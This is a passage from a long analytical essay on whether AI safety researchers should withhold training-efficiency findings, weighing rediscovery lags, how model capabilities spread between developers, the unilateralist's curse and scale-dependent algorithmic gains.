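A faster way to train networks also reduces the compute each experiment needs. The model omits this effect because it treats a finding as a single boost that leaves the rest of research unchanged. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a finding with m = 2 works at the scale of those experiments, researchers can run twice as many of them on the same chips.

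Withholding a finding could continue to delay capabilities even after others rediscover it. Suppose that publishing the finding would have let the field improve its methods 10% faster during the year before rediscovery. Rediscovery gives the field the original boost, but not the extra progress it would have built on the finding that year. With g = 15, the field is still about 15 days behind, so later capabilities also arrive late. The simple formula rules out this continuing delay.

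That gap shrinks or grows depending on how strongly better methods speed up the search for still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which discovery speeds up when methods become 1% more efficient and the number of people and chips stays the same. If the elasticity is below 1, the gap shrinks in proportional terms as research continues. If it is above 1, the gap grows and progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

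Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the elasticity is below 1 for now. Progress would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers suggest the current gain is about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the effect seems to be getting stronger. If the gain passes the 15% threshold, an early efficiency finding could matter much more than the table suggests.

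Bottlenecks, however, limit how much a single finding can raise m. If training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, making one of them twice as efficient gives an overall m of only 1.33. Even if that step required no compute, m would be only 2. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to produce temporary growth spurts, as slower progress on one part of training limits the gains from rapid progress on another.

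A paper that reports a modest gain may also convince other groups that a neglected direction is promising, as H3 convinced the designers of Hyena. Suppose a new schedule has an m of 1.2, and publishing it would quickly lead others to refinements that add another factor of 1.5. The combined gain is 1.8, so withholding the schedule could buy 79 days instead of 25.

But researchers who take up one direction usually drop another. If they would otherwise have found a different improvement worth a factor of 1.5, the extra attention gains the field nothing. A developer can also draw attention by releasing a model without publishing the method behind it. As MIRI points out in its account of catch-up progress, a company that reaches a new level of capability shows everyone else that that level is possible. Rivals may then start looking for the method themselves.

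### Many small findings together

A withholding policy covers more than one finding. If separate gains multiply, the longest delays they can cause add up, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Ten findings with m = 1.1 give a combined gain of about 2.6. At g = 15, withholding all ten could cause a delay of up to 128 days, compared with up to 13 days for one.

In practice, the total is likely to be smaller because improvements overlap. At g = 15, the combined gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured is worth up to 279 days, while the product of the separate gains would be worth 415. Adding up the delays from individual findings could therefore overestimate the total by about half.

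Withholding a finding also stops working once others discover it. If a group of organisations withholds a fifth of all improvements in methods, and others find each one after a year, the rest of the field always lacks a fifth of the last year's progress. If methods improve threefold a year and g is 15, this puts it about 30 days behind. Continuing the policy for ten years doesn't lengthen the delay, because others find old secrets as fast as the group adds new ones. If the group withholds only 1% of improvements, the delay is a day and a half.

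In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter raised the case of Gwern, an essayist who did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities but whom many deep-learning researchers had described as an influence. Another commenter doubted that Gwern explained more than 1%, or even 0.1%, of the variation in capabilities. The first commenter replied that this was the wrong standard because almost no individual explains 0.1%. The commenter added that publication norms, however, could change the speed of capabilities by something like 10%, which might change the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

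The opponent still thought that almost no individual has a substantial effect, but accepted that norms might. The remaining disagreement was about the tradeoff. The opponent thought the proposed norms would also substantially affect interpretability and be bad for safety overall.

Both can be right about the numbers. One researcher's decision may delay progress by hours while the same decision by thousands of people delays it by months, so it makes little sense to judge a norm by the effect of one person following it. But 10% is a large slowdown. Progress that would have taken ten years would take eleven, a far longer delay than the 30 days in the example above. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year whatever researchers publish, the whole slowdown has to come from methods, and their growth rate (in logarithms) would have to fall by about a quarter. Withholding findings for a year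 can't do that. The norms would have to make the field discover less, by preventing people from building on each other's work, or keep many findings secret indefinitely. Safety researchers, who have published few efficiency gains, could hardly achieve this alone.

### What is the extra time worth?

A delay helps only if someone uses the extra time. Suppose a team needs six more months to finish a test for hidden dangerous behaviour, and the first model that needs the test is five months away. A 30-day delay could be very valuable. If the team needs two more years, even a 93-day delay won't let it finish in time, although partial results may still help.

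The same applies to governments. *The Closing Window* warns of the point at which a dangerous model fits on an unmonitored cluster. Keeping a twofold finding secret could postpone that point by up to 230 days on the older baseline, or 84 at MIRI's rate. A government already drafting new rules could use those days, but one with no plans to act would gain little.

Another comment under Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared two possible worlds five years on. In one, capabilities are six months further along, but everyone can easily look inside their models and does so to improve them. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools to do this don't exist. The commenter preferred the first. At g = 15, a single finding would need an m of about 3.9 for withholding it to gain six months, so withholding most findings would gain much less time than that.

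It also matters when the delay occurs. Some safety researchers think the most useful work will begin only when they can study models close to the dangerous level. Suppose that if a finding with m = 2 is published, such a model becomes possible in six months and a dangerous one a year after that. If someone withholds the finding and others discover it after one year, the first model arrives 93 days late but the dangerous one arrives on time. Researchers then have 272 days between the two models instead of 365. If the secret lasts two years, both models arrive 93 days late and researchers still have 365 days between them.

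One objection to withholding is that saved-up improvements may all arrive at once. In the model, effective compute jumps by a factor of m when the finding is rediscovered. With m = 2 and g = 15, every capability that publication would have brought during the previous 93 days appears on the same day. If withheld findings that together gave a tenfold gain in effective compute leaked at once, 310 days of progress would be compressed into one. Real developers would need time to test the methods and train new models, so the jump would be less abrupt, but institutions that adapt by watching each generation of models would still have less time to react.

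Defenders of withholding can reply that developers remain behind where publication would have put them until the finding is rediscovered, and that the jump then only brings them level. The objection therefore holds only if sudden progress is worse than early progress. For one finding with m = 1.1, the jump is only 13 days' worth of progress, which hardly anyone would notice. The reply is weaker if developers respond to slow progress in methods by buying more chips than they otherwise would have. The rediscovered finding would then multiply a larger budget, and capabilities could overtake the level they would have reached had the finding been published at the start.

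## How soon do others find the same thing?

How long secrecy can delay others depends heavily on the rediscovery lag, which nobody has measured directly for training-efficiency findings. The available evidence comes from the history of science, from how quickly developers have matched each other's models, and from techniques that two groups published at nearly the same time.

### Simultaneous discovery in science

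In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Robert Merton took up their question in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. He thought multiple discovery was normal, and that many discoveries look unique only because the other researchers stopped when they heard someone had beaten them. He also noted that scholars had kept rediscovering this theory without developing it further.

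A list like Ogburn and Thomas's can't show how common multiple discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%.

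Structural biology provides better data because researchers who work out a protein's shape usually deposit it confidentially in the Protein Data Bank before publication, so the database also includes the work of teams that published second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to study races between teams. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, there were more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017. Clancy reports that 2.9% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's data had more than one independent discoverer.

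Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its first discoverer dropped it. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. The table extends his calculation to higher rates.

| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Still unfound after 1 year | Still unfound after 5 years | Median wait |
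|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 88% | 27 years |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 1 year |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | under 0.1% | 4 months |

The average paper is a poor guide to how soon others would find a faster way of training networks, because more researchers look for discoveries that are clearly going to matter. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect.

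Others should rediscover a better optimiser quickly, because everyone who trains large models wants one and the loss curve shows whether it works. An explanation like the one in the induction heads paper should take longer, because few people would look for it as a way to design architectures. A safety researcher who finds a faster training schedule while asking an unusual question may be years ahead of anyone else, or only weeks ahead of an engineer who tries every schedule in turn.

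### Evidence from work that stayed hidden

Most of these studies provide little evidence about withheld work, because once a paper is out, the researchers most able to make the same discovery read it and turn to other problems. The best evidence comes from periods when scientists could not read each other's work.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study of paper titles that found the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he could finally ask a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work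 on such problems.

In cryptography, the British intelligence agency GCHQ deliberately withheld a form of public-key encryption that its mathematician Clifford Cocks worked out in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method about four years later, in 1977, and GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997. But this case is famous because somebody rediscovered the method, and techniques that have been neither rediscovered nor revealed can't appear in anyone's data.

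These examples show that a rediscovery lag can last years even when capable people are working on related problems. Lags in machine learning are probably shorter, because thousands of researchers train similar architectures on similar data with the same goal of lowering the loss. This is close to the situation Merton described.

### From GPT-3 to open models

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how other developers caught up. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

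Outsiders could not see the shorter lag at the time because DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. Anyone relying on publication dates would have thought it took 19 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier estimated that DeepMind delayed the paper by nine months and OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four, both partly to limit access to a powerful model.

The main obstacle for most would-be replicators was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Most of the necessary methods were public, so they were a minor obstacle. DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the engineers, but in Cottier's view they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictable the benefits of scaling them up would be.

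He also estimated that if OpenAI had kept both the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers secret, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is close to an estimate of L for a withheld idea, though it is one researcher's judgement. He thought OpenAI might have published earlier than it needed to, and urged developers to question whether they were in a race to publish.

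Others caught up faster in the next well-known case. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but disclosed little about the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a description of its training. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar approach the same week. Both had found that rewarding a model for correct final answers worked without the more elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had expected.

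Four months may be too short an estimate of that lag, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before releasing o1. The release also showed competitors that the approach worked, which a secret finding would not have done. And R1 may have matched o1 less closely than its test scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to more recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

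Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on Epoch AI's capability index. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap was six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

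Other measurements suggest a larger gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

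### Why the lag between models is only indirect evidence

A model's capability depends on its training compute, its data and hundreds of methods. A competitor can match a leading model without finding the same methods, by buying more chips, discovering different improvements, or training on that model's outputs. A competitor may also know every method and still be behind because it has fewer chips.

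How far a competitor's models lag behind a developer's doesn't show how long the competitor will take to rediscover a finding the developer withholds. Suppose the finding doubles effective compute (m = 2), and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. A competitor could already have the finding, making its rediscovery lag zero, and still be four months behind because it has 2.5 times less compute. Another competitor without the finding could draw level by using twice as many chips, and its models would then have no lag even if it never discovered the finding.

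Release dates add a further error because companies don't release a model as soon as they discover the methods behind it. The four-month figure is therefore best read as a rough indication of how long a whole set of advantages lasts. Some of the methods may have spread within days, while others remain secret.

Techniques that were discovered independently give more direct evidence. One such technique lets a model handle longer texts than it was trained on. Many models fail on these texts because they contain position numbers that did not appear in training. In June 2023, a hobbyist writing as kaiokendev and a team at Meta independently reported the same solution, which was to rescale the positions in a long text to fit the range used in training. If the positions are halved, for example, the model treats position 4,000 as position 2,000.

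Meta's team extended models' context length from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768 with at most 1,000 further training steps. Ordinary further training had raised the usable length only to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps. This was a training-efficiency finding, and the team learned just before releasing its paper that a hobbyist had posted the same idea. If either had kept it secret, the other would still have made it public that month.

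Cases like this make the typical lag look shorter than it is. The lag between two independent discoveries is easy to measure when both groups had nearly finished before either published. If kaiokendev had published a year earlier, Meta's researchers would have read the post, and nobody would know how long they would have taken without it. Meta had also released its Llama models four months before, which gave many people the same limitation to work on at the same time.

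Dated lists of withheld findings, which Anthropic and Conjecture could one day publish, would be better evidence. Structural biologists have something close to this in the Protein Data Bank. Without such records, estimates of L for machine learning depend mostly on published work, which is the wrong sample for studying withheld findings.

### How unpublished methods spread

Parallel work is the hardest route to block, because others can reach the same finding without any contact with the original discoverer. Cottier found that most developers who built GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B were making small changes to existing methods, not explicitly trying to replicate GPT-3. He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, software tools and smaller models each make the next step easier. A developer who keeps a training recipe secret but releases the software written for it may therefore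 save others most of the work of reproducing it.

The method can also leave traces in a released model. Anyone who downloads an open model can see its architecture, so a change to how its layers fit together becomes public when the model is released. A learning-rate schedule or a way of selecting data leaves much less obvious evidence.

Leaks and espionage are harder to count. Cottier left them out of his study because he saw no sign that they had mattered for models like GPT-3 up to 2022. But a successful theft may leave no sign, and training methods have become far more valuable commercially since then.

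Findings also spread, more visibly, when staff change employers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that several top researchers, including a co-lead of the Gemini models, had left for competing laboratories. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still bars employees from taking code or documents, but they remember which experiments succeeded and which failed.

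If 50 employees know a method and each has a 10% chance per year of moving to a competitor, the chance that at least one moves within four months is about 83%. Most may keep their promises of confidentiality, but a company with hundreds of people who understand its training methods would need nearly all of them to do so. A safety organisation with a five-person secret project is much better placed, because the same departure rate gives a chance of about 16%.

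### What frontier developers may already know

Frontier developers publish little about how they train their best models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's architecture, data, training compute or training method, citing both competition and safety. Google, whose researchers invented and published the Transformer, stayed more open for longer.

That reportedly changed in 2025. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the embargo applies to work the company considers strategic, and quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI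 innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) mentions stricter vetting but no embargo. All three relay the same *Financial Times* article, so they do not independently confirm the change. That article drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the purpose was to protect the company's competitive edge.

The case for withholding a safety researcher's finding is weaker if the leading developers already use it in secret. Suppose withholding a finding with m = 2 could delay a frontier model by up to 93 days, but there is a 60% chance that the model's developer already has the method. The expected delay is then at most about 37 days. If the developer already has the method, publication would mainly inform everyone else.

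That probability is difficult to estimate from outside. Large companies can run far more training experiments than a small safety organisation, so they have probably tried most simple changes to the optimiser or schedule. But they may still miss some, because engineers with a deadline may leave a working recipe alone, and a company may dismiss a method that fails at small scale. A safety researcher could ask a trusted contact at a frontier developer whether the finding is new, but asking may reveal the finding, and the contact may be unable to reply without disclosing the company's secrets.

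Secrecy at frontier companies has a second effect, which favours withholding. When these companies stop publishing, smaller groups lose a source of ideas and have to make more discoveries themselves. Those groups may therefore take longer to rediscover a method, even though the lag stays near zero at companies that already have it.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several groups hold the same finding, any one of them can make it public without the others' consent. Suppose five groups hold it and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing. The chance that none publishes is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that the finding becomes public is 67%. With ten groups, it rises to 89%.

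Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if every group wants the best outcome. Suppose five groups have the finding and publishing it would do more harm than good, but the evidence is ambiguous and each group has a 20% chance of concluding the opposite. If just one group makes that mistake, it publishes despite the correct judgement of the other four. Joliot's decision to publish on fission in 1939 overrode the American plan for secrecy in the same way, whether or not he was wrong.

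One group's restraint does less to keep a finding private as more groups hold it. If one of the five groups commits never to publish, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the other four will. The chance that at least one of the five publishes would fall to 20% if each group's own chance were about 4.4%.

If the five groups vote, and publish only when at least three are in favour, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 67% to about 6%. If releasing the finding would be beneficial and each group has an 80% chance of recognising this, they would release it 94% of the time under the same rule. Under a rule that requires unanimity, like Conjecture's, they would release it only 33% of the time.

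As with leaks, these figures change if the groups do not decide independently. If all five groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would stay at 20%, and voting would make no difference.

A larger practical problem is that groups holding the same secret usually don't know about each other. A researcher who believes she is the only one with a faster training schedule has nobody to vote with. She could consult outsiders, which risks a leak, or give more weight to what she thinks most informed people would decide.

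She could also use the curse as an excuse to publish first and take the credit, since four other groups may publish anyway. If everyone reasons this way, L becomes short because everyone expects it to be short. Hill and Stein found that structural biology teams who were beaten to publication received only 21% fewer citations, although Clancy notes that the loss grows with the time between the two publications. A safety researcher who waited a few months and then lost the race might still keep most of the recognition.

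### Can AI systems find it sooner?

AI systems that do research could shorten the time before others find the same thing by increasing the total amount of search. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the amount of search, doubling the search halves the average wait. A finding that human researchers would have reproduced in a year, on average, would then take six months.

Companies report rapid growth in automated research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is weak evidence of independent discovery because humans supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks.

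An outside test gave less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, and additional money for graphics chips. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

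The agents' failures are informative about rediscovery because the agents often had the right idea but failed to learn that it was right. They understood the questions and proposed directions that closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and took the negative results as evidence against the ideas. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

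The test can't give a general success rate, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. A system can lead many well-defined tasks inside a company, where people choose the goals and catch mistakes, and still be unable to complete an open-ended project alone.

Training efficiency is closer to the kind of work that agents do well. A program can check whether a new method reaches a fixed loss in less time, and then try thousands of variations. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier large automated search by the company Prime Intellect for ways to speed up NanoGPT training, in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline. An agent already asked to lower the training time doesn't need good taste in research questions to find a better learning-rate schedule.

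This suggests that automation will shorten the lag most for recipes that improve a measurable target in a small experiment. It may do less for explanations whose use only becomes clear later, and for gains that appear only at a scale where each trial is expensive. Agents built on the same few models may also repeat each other's ideas, so they would rediscover common ideas sooner but help little in finding unusual ones.

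## Who gains more from a published finding, developers with much compute or with little?

Publication gives a finding to every developer at once, but they don't all benefit equally. A small developer may be able to train a model it could not afford before, while the largest can train one that no developer could train before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models both effects. It adapts an earlier model of methods that need less data, from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020).

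### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, money buys computation and computation buys performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on a training run, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, while a training-efficiency finding improves f_a.

A better f_a lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can achieve (the performance effect). The access effect can be large. The cost of training a model to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because both chips and methods improved.

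Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. A first improvement in efficiency brings X within the large developer's reach, a second within the company's, and a third within the individual's. By then, the large developer can train models with capabilities well beyond X. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore keep appearing first at large developers and later spread to those with less compute.

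If a finding multiplies effective compute by the same factor m at every scale, the ratios of effective compute between developers don't change. But the same improvement may be worth more to some developers than to others. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that raises user engagement by 5%, which earns more for a company that already has many users.

The large developer's lead can also shrink when performance approaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more efficient method helps latecomers catch up but gives the leader almost nothing. The lead can grow when a product must reach a threshold before it is useful. A self-driving car has little commercial value until it is safe enough to sell, and a finding that gets only one company to that level may give it a temporary monopoly. In fields such as algorithmic trading,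 where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a slight lead can be very valuable.

A lead matters for safety if the leader can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Where attack is that much easier than defence, the access effect is dangerous however far ahead the leader is. Some biological models also already take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so halving the compute needed for such a model would enable few more developers to train one.

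### Three developers and one dangerous capability

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and three developers can use 10²⁶, 6 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁴. The table compares a finding that doubles everyone's effective compute with one whose gain depends on scale.

| Developer | Before the finding | Gain of 2 for everyone | Scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ (m = 4) |
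| Middle | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ (m = 1.3) |
| Small | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ (no gain) |

Publishing the uniform finding lets the middle developer build the dangerous model, which raises the number of developers who can from one to two. If the scale-dependent finding is published instead, the middle developer still falls short by a factor of 1.28, and the large developer's advantage over it grows from 17-fold to 51-fold.

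The middle developer still gets some benefit. If its budget is fixed and other methods improve threefold a year, it reaches the capability in 82 days with the finding and 170 days without it. Even a strongly scale-dependent finding therefore speeds up the spread of the capability somewhat, but it advances the frontier more.

### Which gains grow with compute?

To test real innovations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

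| Innovation | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| The best of three common learning-rate schedules instead of the others | under 1.05 |

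They also reversed four components together to recreate an early Transformer. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the recreated one, although the gains from the four components, measured separately, multiply to 3.55.

Next, they tested whether the gains changed with scale. They trained modern Transformers, early-style Transformers and LSTMs in sizes from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each family they fitted the scaling law loss = E + A · C^(−α), with E fixed at 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for early-style ones and 0.067 for LSTMs.

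The two kinds of Transformer have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save about the same share of compute at any scale. The choice of optimiser made little difference to the exponent either. LSTMs, however, fall further behind as budgets grow. If a developer spends B on a new method, and the old method would have needed m · B to reach the same loss, the two scaling laws imply that

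m is proportional to B^(α_new/α_old − 1)

For the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the exponent of B is about 0.39, so a tenfold larger budget makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. The large developer in the example has 17 times the middle one's budget. At this rate, if the middle developer gains 1.3, the large one gains 3.9, close to the 4 in the table. The small developer's gain would be 0.65, so the new method would be worse for it than the old one.

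Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain in the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it in experiments, by assuming that Chinchilla's formula for the loss is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. The gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. But it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

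Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical 2023 budget for notable models, gives a combined gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs from all the innovations. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over about a decade was perhaps only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought. Developers with little compute may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

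### Replies and later tests

The large total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper used experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about budgets near 10²³, and that the scale dependence might change between those scales. It also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

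The total is sensitive to the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Few researchers have looked for better settings for large LSTMs, and finding them could also narrow the gap.

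Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, suggests that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute, so larger developers benefit more.

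Data selection may favour smaller developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data was 12.0 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest model recipe was 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent.

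Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites evidence that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, publishing a way to choose better training text would help developers with little compute most, while publishing a new architecture could do more for frontier developers. But Patel and Han's experiment was small, and they warn that it could have missed improvements in model design that matter only at larger scales.

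### What a test on small models can show

A safety researcher who measures the gain m only on a small model can't tell who would benefit from publication, because the gain may shrink with size, as Muon's did, or grow. In the calculation for Kaplan's and Chinchilla's advice, a researcher testing at 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen a gain of only 1.2 and might have approved publication, although the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would have been 18.

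Measuring the gain at several model sizes helps if the comparisons are fair. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross more than once as the learning rate falls, so comparing them before the end of training can misidentify the better one. The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. Muon was the best optimiser when models trained on relatively little data for their size, but the optimisers Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

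Gundlach and colleagues add that a method may improve large models but make small ones worse. A researcher without much compute would probably discard it, so it would never reach an infohazard review.

The same pattern affects who rediscovers a withheld finding. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent gains easier to notice. It estimates that even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM about 100-fold at today's scale, so hardly anyone running large experiments could miss the difference. Frontier developers, who would benefit most from a scale-dependent finding, may therefore also be the quickest to rediscover it. If they discover it later, when their budgets are bigger, the gain will be larger.

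### When a frontier developer keeps the finding

Suppose the large developer in the example discovers the uniform twofold gain, keeps it secret and uses it. Its effective compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶, while the other developers' effective compute stays the same. Its advantage over the middle developer grows from 17-fold to 33-fold. The middle developer takes 170 days to reach the dangerous capability, or less if it rediscovers the finding before then.

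If a large developer withholds a finding but uses it, the frontier moves just as fast as if it had published, and only other developers are delayed. A safety organisation that trains no large models can also delay the frontier by withholding a finding. For a company such as Anthropic, which trains frontier models and generally does not publish efficiency research, the effect depends on whether it uses what it withholds.

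Some developers seem to have lasting private advantages. Mertens and colleagues estimated by regression that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. These advantages include better data, better engineering and the use of other models as teachers, as well as unpublished methods. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold difference between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

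At the frontier, though, compute explained 80–90% of the performance. The top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, which had a far larger effect than any company's methods. Private methods mattered more for building small models that performed well for their size.

Mertens and colleagues' result may not conflict with the finding that large developers gain most from better algorithms, because their regression assigns each developer a single efficiency factor for models of every size. It therefore can't detect a method whose advantage grows with compute. If a better architecture helps only when a developer has a lot of compute, the regression may attribute the benefit to the compute.

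### Containment or concentration of power?

The case for containment is that withholding a finding could lengthen the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to careless or malicious actors. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use that time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They don't argue for keeping efficiency research secret, though they advise developers to be cautious about speeding up the spread of advanced AI. Withholding a finding could also make a coordinated pause easier, since a pause is likely to work only while few developers can train the models it covers.

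The risk of a disaster rises with the number of developers able to build a dangerous model, even if each is fairly careful. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, 20 developers together have a 33% chance of causing at least one that year.

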